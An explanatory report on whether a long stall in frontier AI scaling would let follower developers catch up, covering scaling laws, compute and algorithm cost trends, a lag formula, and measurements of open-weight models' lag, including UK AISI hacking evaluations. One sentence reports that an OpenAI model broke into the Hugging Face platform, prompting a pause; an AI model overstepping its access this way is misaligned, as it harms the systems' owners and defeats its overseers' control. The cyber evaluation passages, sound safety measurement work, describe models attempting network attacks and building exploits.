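# The spread of frontier AI capability during a long scaling stall

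## What is a scaling stall, and why might it spread AI capability?

A scaling stall is a hypothetical period of years in which the best artificial intelligence models stop improving, or improve far more slowly than before. These are large language models and their descendants, programs that learn from huge quantities of text, code and images. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sell them as assistants and as agents that carry out work on a computer. Since about 2020 these companies have made their models more capable largely by using more computation, which is called scaling. Each step costs several times as much as the one before. A further step may bring no improvement, or nobody may want to pay for it. The developers behind the leaders might then catch up, and any later advance would begin with far more developers near the frontier.

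A developer first pretrains a model by having it predict the next fragment of a text, over trillions of fragments (tokens). Each error shifts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Much of the training that follows is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an automatic check rewards successful attempts. Running the finished model is called inference. All of this uses compute, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic. For years developers put most of their extra compute into pretraining. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first "reasoning" models, which work through long chains of intermediate text before they answer. Since then the leading companies have relied more on reinforcement learning and inference.

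The frontier is the highest capability any model has reached at a given date, and a follower is a developer below the frontier that is trying to reach it. Few developers reach the frontier, mostly because of the cost. By common estimates, OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest models of 2024, xAI's Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, took about fifteen times as much, on systems of some 100,000 Nvidia chips that cost $4 billion to $5 billion to build. Chips in such numbers are scarce, and so are engineers who have run training at that size. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that companies were willing to spend so much partly because researchers had found "scaling laws", regular relationships between compute, data and how well a model predicts text. Before paying billions for a training run, a company could use these laws to forecast the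 result.

Some developers keep their models on their own servers, while others publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that these models have trailed the leading ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

A stall could have any of three causes. In a ceiling stall, more computation no longer increases capability. In a budget stall, more computation would still help, but spending on it stops growing. In a deliberate pause, the leading developers choose to hold back or a government orders them to. The cause affects what followers can do, because an obstacle that stops the leaders may not stop the developers behind them.

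### The argument in four steps

The case for expecting a stall to spread capability, and for worrying about it, runs as follows.

1. Frontier capability stops rising, or nearly stops, for some years.
2. During those years the cost of reaching any given level of capability keeps falling.
3. Followers therefore arrive at the leaders' level, until many developers stand there together.
4. When progress resumes, the advance towards dangerous AI starts from many places instead of a few, and governments and developers find it harder to control.

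Whether the frontier stops, whether costs keep falling and whether followers catch up are empirical questions, and data on them exists or could be collected. The last step of the argument combines a prediction with a judgement about institutions. The prediction is that the next advance would start from many places, which depends on how fast a new method spreads among equally strong developers. The judgement is that many starting places are harder to govern than a few. Serious critics disagree, because they worry more about capability being concentrated in a few developers than spread among many.

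There is good evidence that AI costs fall, but it mostly concerns inference, the cost of using a trained model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses a large set of current and historical prices for running benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. The price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of five to ten per year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Part of that fall comes from better chips and algorithms, and part from economic forces such as competition, which can lower prices without lowering production costs. A follower that wants its own frontier model also has to pay for training, and the cost of training may not have fallen as fast.

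Hardware is a steadier measure, because the same chips serve both purposes. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's P100 from 2016 with its recent GB300. The newer chip costs about 5.5 times as much in constant dollars and has roughly 200 times the performance, so it is about 37 times more cost-effective. That is an improvement of about 1.5 times per year over roughly nine years. At that rate, a follower relying on better chips alone would wait almost six years for a frontier training run to become ten times cheaper. The rest of any rapid catch-up has to come from better methods.

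Caputo's essay comes closer than anything else in the legal literature to the step about followers. Pretraining at scale needs so many chips and so much energy that only a few large companies can do it, and regulators can find those companies by tracking these resources. If scaling up pretraining stops being worthwhile, he expects many more companies to produce frontier models, and he thinks regulators will then need more than a general sense of which models matter. His "pretraining frontier" is the limit of what pretraining alone can achieve under current resource constraints, and he expects companies to get past it by other routes, above all through reasoning at inference time. Capability therefore keeps rising in his account as the field spreads out, whereas a full stall requires every route to slow down at once.

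### Is a stall under way?

No stall was visible in the data by autumn 2026. The broadest single measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI computes from scores on 41 benchmarks. Few models have been tested on all 41, so Epoch estimates how hard each benchmark is from the models tested on several. Models that do well on harder benchmarks get higher scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

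Epoch AI reports that the frontier on this index has advanced linearly, by 14 points per year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The record rose at a little under 15 points per year from o1-mini (136.6) to GPT-5, and at the same pace from GPT-5 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (162.5, June 2026). No model beat Fable 5 in the next two months, though GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 came within a point and a half of it. Pauses of this length are common in the series and mean little. The 90% confidence interval around Fable 5's score is more than six points wide, or about five months of progress at the recent rate, so a real slowdown would have to last most of a year before it showed up clearly in the index.

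Later releases have ended that pause. The newest models from the same two companies, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, top the index, as Hong (2026) notes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Hong also tried these two and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. That is a reason to distrust the index as a measure of usefulness, but it is weak evidence of a stall, since a model can fall short of a human professional and still be much better than last year's.

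The longer history gives less reason to assume that the straight line will continue. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts growth at about 8 points per year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, though it warns that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. The acceleration roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. Models without reasoning have improved by only 6 points per year. GPT-4.5, which took far more pretraining compute than its predecessors, scored 137.6 in February 2025, five points below the reasoning model o1, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Developers moved their effort to reasoning models, so the 6-point figure probably understates what pretraining could have achieved with their full attention. Even so, much of the recent pace seems to depend on one new way of using compute, which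 developers found at about the time that pretraining was giving disappointing results.

Of the three kinds of stall, a deliberate pause came closest to happening. In August 2026 OpenAI decided to slow its frontier development after one of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. When GPT-6 Astra launched in September, Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* raised the possibility that it would be the company's last major model for a while. OpenAI then abandoned the planned rollout of the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, and AI executives jointly called for a slowdown in research, as Live Science reported in *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. But OpenAI's restraint lasted only a few months. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which by the company's own figures in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* scores 5.2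 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

### Who expects a slowdown, and why

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who has written a series of essays on AI and compute, bases his expectation on the scaling laws themselves. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, he points out that each halving of a model's remaining error has taken about a million times more compute. If error E falls with compute C as

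E ∝ C^(−a),

then a halving for every factor of 10⁶ means that a = log₁₀2 / 6, or about 0.05. Ten times the compute takes about 11% off the error, and the next 11% costs ten times more again. The law has held over many orders of magnitude, which people usually cite as a point in its favour. Ord accepts that it holds and thinks it a bad bargain. Developers have already paid for one halving, a second would cost another factor of a million, and he doubts that anyone could pay for a third.

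In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, from February 2026, Ord predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026", because a batch of new compute was about to arrive and further engineering improvements were still possible. He added that benchmarks might miss the slowdown, because extra inference can raise a score while the cost per task rises steeply, and a test that ignores cost records only the score. This objection applies to the ECI, which is built from scores. OpenAI's figures for GPT-6.2 Astra show the opposite pattern, with higher scores for less money, though they come from the seller and compare only two models. Reinforcement learning works where a computer can verify the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming, but Ord worries that it may leave other abilities unchanged.

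The best reply to Ord is that effective compute (compute adjusted for the efficiency of the methods that use it) would keep growing quickly even if spending levels off. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that better algorithms multiply effective compute by roughly 3 per year and better hardware by 1.4. Together they multiply it by about 4.2 per year, or tenfold every 1.6 years, with investment fixed as a share of GDP. The post also notes that the industry has twice found a new approach when an old one ran short.

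Between 2022 and 2024, the compute in the largest training runs grew nearly fourfold per year, and with the same allowance for algorithms, effective compute grew about elevenfold per year. On these numbers, a budget stall that cut this to 4.2-fold would markedly slow the growth of effective compute, by around 40% in orders of magnitude per year, but growth would continue. At 4.2-fold per year, Ord's factor of a million would take nearly ten years. The figure for algorithms may also be too generous, because researchers find better methods partly by running large experiments, which also need compute.

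Other forecasters focus on money and time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors facing bills of hundreds of billions of dollars and uncertain returns will build and deploy one round, then see what it earns before deciding on the next. Larger projects also take longer to go from start to product, which slows each round further. Cost trends support this argument. The price of a frontier training system has been rising about sixfold every two years, and at that rate a system would cost about $150 billion in 2028 and $900 billion in 2030.

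The bleakest forecast, in the forum post *Slowdown After 2028*, is that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Repeating the six years of scaling that followed the release of ChatGPT would then take 20 to 25 years. Natural text would run out at about the same time, and the post suggests that reasoning training could not make up for the loss if it mostly draws out abilities the model already gained in pretraining, as it may.

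Concerns about data have already caused one premature alarm. In early 2025, Caputo cited an estimate that the world holds around 300 trillion tokens of text, of which leading models seemed to use about 15 trillion, and reported that several companies were disappointed with their latest pretraining runs. Over the next year and a half, the frontier rose by almost 20 index points. The researchers who said that pretraining was running into trouble may well have been right, but developers found another way to make progress. Predictions of a stall based on the limits of one method need to account for that possibility. A shortage of money, chips or electricity would be harder to get around, because every method uses them.

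The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by an expert group under Yoshua Bengio, considers a slowdown or plateau, continued progress at the current rate, and a dramatic acceleration all plausible between now and 2030. It gives shortages of data or energy as examples of what might cause a slowdown or plateau.

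## When would a stall let followers catch up?

Even if frontier capability leveled off before 2030, followers would not automatically catch up. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses a simple model of how falling costs affect rich and poor developers to explain why cheaper training usually leaves the leaders ahead.

### Why cheaper training does not normally close the gap

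In the model, a developer spends i dollars on training compute. The price-performance of hardware, f_h, converts the dollars into b operations, and algorithmic efficiency, f_a, converts the operations into performance p:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

Pilz and colleagues combine the two into a single function, p = f_c(i), which they call compute investment efficiency. They use "performance" for something a developer can measure directly, such as how well a language model predicts the next word, and "capability" for what the model can then do, such as solving a coding problem.

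Both conversions improve with time. The price-performance of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Every nine months between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the compute needed for 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. Training a model to that accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Together, the two trends would have cut the cost about 160-fold over those four years, not far from the actual fall of more than 200-fold.

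The curve f_c plots performance on the vertical axis against spending on the horizontal axis. When efficiency improves, the curve shifts up and to the left. The leftward shift is the access effect, in which a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. The upward shift is the performance effect, in which a given budget buys more performance. Both effects come from the same shift, so every developer on the curve gets both at once.

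Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a constant budget and the same access to better hardware and methods. The large investor is the first to reach the level of performance that some useful capability requires, followed by the company and then the individual. By the time the individual gets there, the large investor has reached levels that the other two cannot. Falling costs therefore both spread capabilities and keep the leader ahead. In practice, the leaders have also raised their budgets much faster than anyone else. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023.

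The split between these two effects comes from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which applied it to data. One might expect firms with little data to catch up with data-rich ones if machine learning needed less of it, and the paper concluded that this intuition was only partly right. In one version of its model, an efficiency gain works as if every firm had *a* times more data, so performance f(d) becomes f(a × d). Every firm gets the same multiple, so their order does not change. Likewise, if two developers both become six times more efficient in their use of compute, a tenfold difference in compute between them still has the effect of a tenfold difference.

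### What a ceiling changes

But if the curve flattens at the top, a leader there gains almost nothing when the curve moves upwards, because its performance is already near the ceiling. Followers lower down still benefit as the curve moves left, and each year they can afford performance closer to the ceiling. Pilz and colleagues conclude that a ceiling weakens the performance effect, leaves the access effect unchanged, and gradually erodes the leaders' performance advantage. Their example is handwritten digit recognition, where programs passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and further progress has hardly mattered since.

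A performance ceiling can be technical or practical. A model reaches a technical ceiling when it has extracted everything relevant from a fixed set of training data with a fixed design. The paper that proposed this idea reported such a ceiling only in a simplified experiment and suggested that most applications were far from it. A practical ceiling appears when performance still improves but nobody benefits, as with a voice-controlled device that already recognises every command it accepts.

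It is hard to say which of these a ceiling on general-purpose language models would resemble. The models have no single task to finish, so a practical ceiling across all their uses seems unlikely. A technical ceiling is easier to imagine, but it would apply to a particular method and stock of data, so a new method could lift it. Followers catch up under a ceiling only if methods keep getting cheaper for years without also raising the best performance. This has happened in digit recognition. In language models, however, the same researchers look for both kinds of improvement, and with reasoning models they found one that raised the best performance.

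Tucker and colleagues also point out that a small gain near the ceiling can be worth a great deal. If a system completes a task correctly with probability p, it completes on average p / (1 − p) tasks before its first error. At 99% that is 99 tasks, and at 99.9% it is 999. The two systems would score less than a percentage point apart on a benchmark, but a company that wanted to leave one unsupervised would strongly prefer the more reliable one. Followers could therefore appear to have caught up while the leaders kept most of the commercial advantage. This matters more for agents that carry out long chains of steps, where one mistake can spoil the rest, than for a chatbot whose user reads every answer.

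Diminishing returns can have a similar effect without any ceiling. On Ord's version of the scaling law, a follower with a tenth of the leader's effective compute has about 12% more error. That ratio stays the same however far both advance, but the absolute difference shrinks as the error shrinks. Whether the leader's advantage then fades depends on how much the last errors matter, a question Tucker and colleagues raise.

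### The lag in months

Neither paper uses the model to calculate a time lag. The formula below does, using published growth rates, but the formula and the resulting lags are new and have no independent support in the literature.

Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor g every year, and a follower always has 1/R of it. If the leader has E at some date, the follower has E / R. The follower reaches E after T years, when

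(E / R) × g^T = E

which gives g^T = R, and therefore

T = ln R / ln g.

The lag grows with the logarithm of the compute gap, so a follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute waits only twice as long as one with a tenth. The lag also shrinks as g rises, so rapid progress makes followers look close in time even when they are far behind in resources.

A tenfold gap in compute is a reasonable starting point. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the training compute needed for a given capability about sixfold per year. Published estimates range from 3-fold to 60-fold according to *The Closing Window* (2026), but three collected in the forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic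 progress (v2)* fall between roughly 3 and 4, so a threefold rate is also worth trying. One can assume that compute grows fivefold per year, slightly faster than the doubling every six months that Pilz and colleagues cite for the largest models since 2010. If budgets stay flat, compute grows only 1.4-fold per year, through better hardware.

| Compute growth per year | Lag if algorithms improve 6-fold per year | Lag if algorithms improve 3-fold per year |
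|---|---|---|
| 5-fold (budgets rising) | 8 months (g = 30) | 10 months (g = 15) |
| 1.4-fold (budgets flat) | 13 months (g = 8.4) | 19 months (g = 4.2) |

At fourfold compute growth, the top left figure would be nearly nine months instead of eight. The uncertainty about algorithms matters more, particularly once budgets stop growing and most of the remaining progress comes from algorithms.

When the frontier slows down, a follower takes longer to close the same capability gap, so a longer lag in months does not mean that it has fallen further behind in capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), the source of the sixfold estimate, assumed nothing about time or compute when they designed the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the frontier's straight-line rise is not built into the scale. If effective compute grows exponentially while capability grows linearly, each tenfold increase in effective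 compute adds about the same number of points. At the current 14 points per year, and with g = 30, a tenfold increase adds about 9.5 points. A follower with a tenth of the compute is then about 9.5 points behind, whether the frontier is moving quickly or slowly.

### Three kinds of stall compared

In a ceiling stall the gap closes, and the formula gives the time it takes. A follower with a tenth of the compute needed to reach the ceiling gets there in 8 to 19 months on the figures in the table. One with a hundredth needs a little over two years with flat budgets and sixfold algorithmic progress, and a little over three years with threefold progress. The amount of compute the leader has used doesn't affect these times. If the leader has used five times more than the ceiling required, the extra compute has added no capability, and a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute has half of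 what it needs.

After a five-year stall at g = 4.2, reaching the ceiling would cost about 1/1,300 of the original outlay, so a training run that cost $1 billion at the start would cost under $800,000. Universities and small companies could afford that. This holds only if algorithmic progress continues at full speed for all five years and advances made by leading developers also work for small ones.

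Followers don't catch up in a budget stall, because everyone's spending is flat, the shares of compute are fixed, and better chips and algorithms help leaders and followers equally. With sixfold algorithmic progress a year, the lag from a tenfold compute gap rises from 8 to 13 months over roughly the first year and then stays there. Followers catch up only if their budgets keep rising while the leaders' do not. A follower that doubles its spending every year would be only about five months behind after two years and would close a tenfold gap in about 3.3 years.

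Whether followers can catch up depends on why the leaders stopped. Epoch AI notes that the top labs do not use much of the world's AI compute, but that their use has grown faster than the total. Once their share is large, their growth depends on how fast manufacturers produce chips. A follower would then have to outbid the leaders or other users for scarce hardware. If the leaders stopped because investors lost patience, chips would be easier to get, but a follower that relies on the same investors would also struggle to raise money. Followers with another source of funds, such as a government or a profitable parent company, would be best placed to keep spending.

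Followers would catch up most easily during a deliberate pause that they did not join. The frontier would stay where it was, and a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would reach it in about 8 months if its own compute and methods kept improving at the fast rate (g = 30), or in about 13 months with a flat budget. By the end of a year at the fast rate, it would pass the frontier and have three times the effective compute used to reach it. OpenAI's slowdown in 2026 lasted a few months, which by this estimate was too short for a follower with a tenth of its compute to catch up.

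Pilz and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. They discuss a proposal that frontier developers collectively halt work on models they judge too dangerous, and expect it to work only while few developers can build such models. During an extended pause, the access effect would let more and more developers build them, and stopping them would need global coordination and strict oversight of compute. The proposal's defenders could reply that a leader could stop training large models but keep buying chips and improving its methods, then regain its lead with one new training run. The leader would lose some months at the frontier, but it would lose the lead itself if it also halted research and investment.

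### Would algorithms keep improving?

All these figures assume that algorithms improve as fast during the stall as before it. This is the weakest assumption in the calculation, and it matters considerably for a budget stall.

If budgets stayed flat and algorithms kept improving sixfold per year, g would be 8.4 and the index would rise by almost 9 points per year. That is slightly faster than the frontier moved before April 2024, so few people would call it a stall. A shortage of money could hold the frontier nearly still for years only if algorithmic progress also slowed, and followers rely on that progress too.

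Algorithmic progress could plausibly slow too, since finding better methods also takes compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a standard equation from the economics of ideas, in which the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the compute spent on experiments and on how hard new ideas are to find. Under that equation, the growth rate of experiment compute determines the long-run growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. Suppose experiment compute had been growing fivefold per year and now grows only 1.4-fold. A further calculation with the same equation implies that algorithmic progress would eventually slow from sixfold to about 1.5-fold per year. Effective compute would then grow only about twofold per year, and a tenfold gap would become a lag of a little over three years. In this case the frontier does stall, but followers hardly catch up.

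The equation leaves out human and automated research labour because it assumes that compute is the tighter constraint. If AI systems could do much of the research and needed few large experiments, algorithmic progress might continue regardless of budgets. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* also gives evidence against so sharp a slowdown. It looks at how much compute individual innovations needed and concludes that only very tight restrictions on compute would dramatically slow algorithmic progress. A stall that held budgets at their present, very high level would be a much looser restriction.

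Small developers may benefit less from new methods than large ones. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), many of the important improvements help mainly at large scale. Developers who were scaling along the compute frontier gained efficiency by factors in the tens of thousands, while smaller developers' gains were closer to those from better hardware. If so, a follower cannot use the leader's rate of progress in the formula, and the gap in effective compute is larger than the tenfold gap in compute.

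*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute, T, to use them. Beyond that point, capability stays at T². A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would then be stuck at a hundredth of the leader's level on the paper's scale, however good its algorithms became. With flat budgets, it could advance only through better chips. If chips improved 1.4-fold per year, the follower would need almost seven years to reach the leader's starting level.

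The same paper offers a more hopeful reading for followers. Researchers may have found methods that suit huge training runs because they had huge training runs to improve. If compute stopped growing for a long time, they might look for ways to use small runs better, as academic labs already do to some extent. A long budget stall would, after a while, produce progress that small developers can use. Nobody has observed such a stall, so the evidence cannot settle which reading is right. The leaders' advantage would last about as long as the stall in the extreme case, but would start to shrink once research changed direction if the hopeful reading is right.

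### Does the formula fit the lag we observe?

Open-weight models currently lag by four months, which gives a rough test of the formula. That is half the lag the formula gives for a tenfold gap at g = 30. To produce a four-month lag with R = 10, g would have to be 1,000. With compute growing fivefold per year, algorithms would have to improve 200-fold per year, and none of the published estimates comes near that.

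With R = 3 and g = 30, however, the formula gives a lag of just under four months. Total spending may be the wrong measure, which would partly explain how a company with a tenth of the money could behave like one with a third. Epoch AI found that final training runs use only a minority of research compute, and a company that can learn from the frontier should need fewer experiments, leaving more compute for the final run. Among the companies Epoch AI examined, MiniMax fitted that expectation and Z.ai (Zhipu AI) did not. The split between experiments and final runs can hardly explain everything, because Epoch AI's rough estimates also give a tenfold gap in training compute between o1 and DeepSeek-R1, the open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its figure for o1 is speculative, however.

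Copying is a better candidate. Followers can train on the outputs of stronger models (distillation), and Epoch AI guesses that this narrows a tenfold compute gap "several times". Narrowing it threefold would leave a gap of about 3.3, close to the R = 3 that fits. The agreement is encouraging, but it rests on a loose guess and a single observed lag.

An alternative is to keep R at 10 and assume that followers' efficiency improves much faster than leaders'. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, tracked the least compute that any model had used to reach each capability level. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that this minimum falls about 60-fold each year. Combined with fivefold yearly compute growth, that gives g = 300 and a lag of a little under five months, also close to the observed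 one. But the estimate already includes whatever followers gained by copying, so using it to explain why followers are close is partly circular.

The formula also has limitations that adjusting R or g cannot fix. It treats the compute gap as constant, although leaders have often raised their budgets faster than anyone else. It applies only to developers who train their own models, so it misses what happens when a company publishes a frontier model's parameters, which immediately cuts everyone else's lag on that model to zero. It also treats compute as the main ingredient and ignores differences in data and engineering skill.

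It also leaves out how long that work takes. Epoch AI estimates that a new training run might take three months, so a follower that waited for a leader's release before starting would need at least that long, even if it understood the new method immediately. The observed lag is four months, which would leave about a month to work out how to reproduce the result. Followers may keep to that lag by starting before the leader's release or by improving a model they have already pretrained.

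## How far behind the frontier are followers now?

The four-month lag is an average from a single index, and other measurements from 2026 range from about two to ten months. The estimates vary partly because followers are closer to the frontier in some skills than in others, and partly because people measure the lag differently. Several common measurement choices make followers look closer than they probably are.

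### Looking back to find the date

Most analysts measure the lag by taking the score of a follower's model and counting the days since a leading model first reached it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, does this with scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. On 4 November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 337 on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. Nobody had published a better open-weight model by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, came out on 1 December with a score of 323. Claude Fable 5 had reached that level 175 days earlier, or 177 days by 3 December.

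Artificial Analysis builds the Progress Index much as Epoch AI builds the ECI, so that models from different years share one scale.

A lag found this way measures the age of the follower's capability. It doesn't predict how long the follower will need to reach the current leader. On 3 December that leader was Claude Fable 5.2, with a score of 368, and nobody could know how long an open-weight model would take to match it.

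Lag estimates for single models also jump about, because the frontier rises in steps. Epoch AI gives Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, an ECI score of 151.6, which falls between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). If those are the nearest closed models, the first closed model to score at least as high as Kimi K2.6 was Gemini 3 Pro, five months earlier. Had Kimi K2.6 scored two points less, it would have been GPT-5, more than eight months earlier. Two points is well within the error, since the confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, or over nine months of frontier progress at 14 points per year. Averages over many releases are more reliable than any one model's lag.

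A stall would make it more misleading to measure a follower's lag in months. If the frontier stayed flat for three years, a follower half a point below it would appear to be three years behind, although hardly any user could tell the two models apart. The gap in points would be a better guide during that period.

### Lags in general capability

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of three months, or about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). By May 2026, its estimate was four months and 8 points.

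The four-month lag and the 8-point gap do not match well. At 14 points per year, the frontier needs almost seven months to climb 8 points. Epoch AI compares the 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Both figures are averages over a frontier that moves unevenly, so they can differ without either being wrong, but the four-month figure makes followers look closer to the frontier.

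Other look-back measures of general capability mostly agree with the lower figure. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks 324 open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's main index, placed GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai 3.4 months behind in June 2026. The smallest gap it lists is 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the largest is 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and by Raschka's count that model was only 130 days behind. A single release can more than halve the lag, which then grows again until the next release.

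Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that the gap between open-weight models and the frontier has been shrinking over the longer run. They argue that each benchmark suits only its own period, so they split the history of language models into three eras and chose a set of tests for each. They then measured the time from the era's first leading model until an open-weight model beat it on those tests. In the reasoning era, the updated DeepSeek-R1 overtook o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the present era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. They conclude that the time to catch up halves with each era.

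Three eras are weak evidence for a law, and the halving depends on when the third one starts. The paper dates it from Opus 4.5, as most experts do, although GPT-5.2 scored higher on the paper's own tests. If the era starts with GPT-5.2 instead, the time fell only from 8.5 months to 6.

Forecasts based on such trends have a poor record so far. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin's post for the AI company Doubleword, used the look-back gap to predict the day an open-weight model would catch up with the frontier. On that day, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind.

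### Cyber skills

Governments have measured hacking, a dangerous skill, more carefully than general capability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested the hacking ability of frontier models since 2023. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave its first public estimate of how far open-weight models lag in this skill, four to seven months. Its earlier internal tests had found a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

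The shorter end of the new range comes from 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. The easiest suit a technically minded novice, and only eight require an expert with ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex from four months before, both overall and at each of the four difficulty levels. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

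The longer end of the range comes from tests on simulated company networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack by itself. One of these, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on this test is more than seven months, longer than the headline range suggests, because it finished below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the cyber frontier even when new.

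AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks, and because a model may stall on them by losing track of a long task rather than by lacking hacking skill. The institute made no special effort to draw out the open-weight models' best performance, so it has probably underestimated them slightly. It also warns that the result does not show whether open-weight models will match the large jumps of April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared.

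The open-weight models were also much cheaper to run. A 100-million-token run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI also compared costs on the tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

| Open-weight model | Cost per task | Closed model of similar skill | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 |
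| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 |

These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so actual costs may differ. The factor of 45 for DeepSeek is large enough that the gap would still be wide after a sizable error. On these tasks, someone who needs only the frontier capability of five months ago could get it for a small fraction of the leaders' price.

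Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed within weeks. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested it and updated their findings in August. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven out of ten.

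The other test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, GLM-5.2 24% and the leading American models 76% on average, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 was thus about a seventh of the way from GLM-5.2 to the leaders. It never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, which the leaders achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

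UK AISI and CAISI did not convert these scores into months, and they call the results preliminary. They had also switched off the safeguards on the American models, so the comparison is with those models' full capability, which is more than customers get. Still, the contrast with Kimi K3's general scores is striking. Raschka puts the model 95 days behind the frontier when its weights came out. Cloutier and colleagues found that it could outscore Claude Fable 5 on their agent tests, though they preferred Fable for their daily work. The Decoder suggests that the way Moonshot may have copied from Anthropic's models could explain the difference.

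Later data do not show the cyber lag shrinking further. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on its cyber index, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Even with that lag, the model had considerable skill. In another Epoch AI test, it used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

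### Private tests show a wider gap

Developers can train on public benchmarks, deliberately or because the questions leaked into their training data. Cloutier and colleagues note that developers can also build practice tasks that closely mimic a public test. Leaders can do this too, but a follower that wants attention for a cheap model may have more reason to do so.

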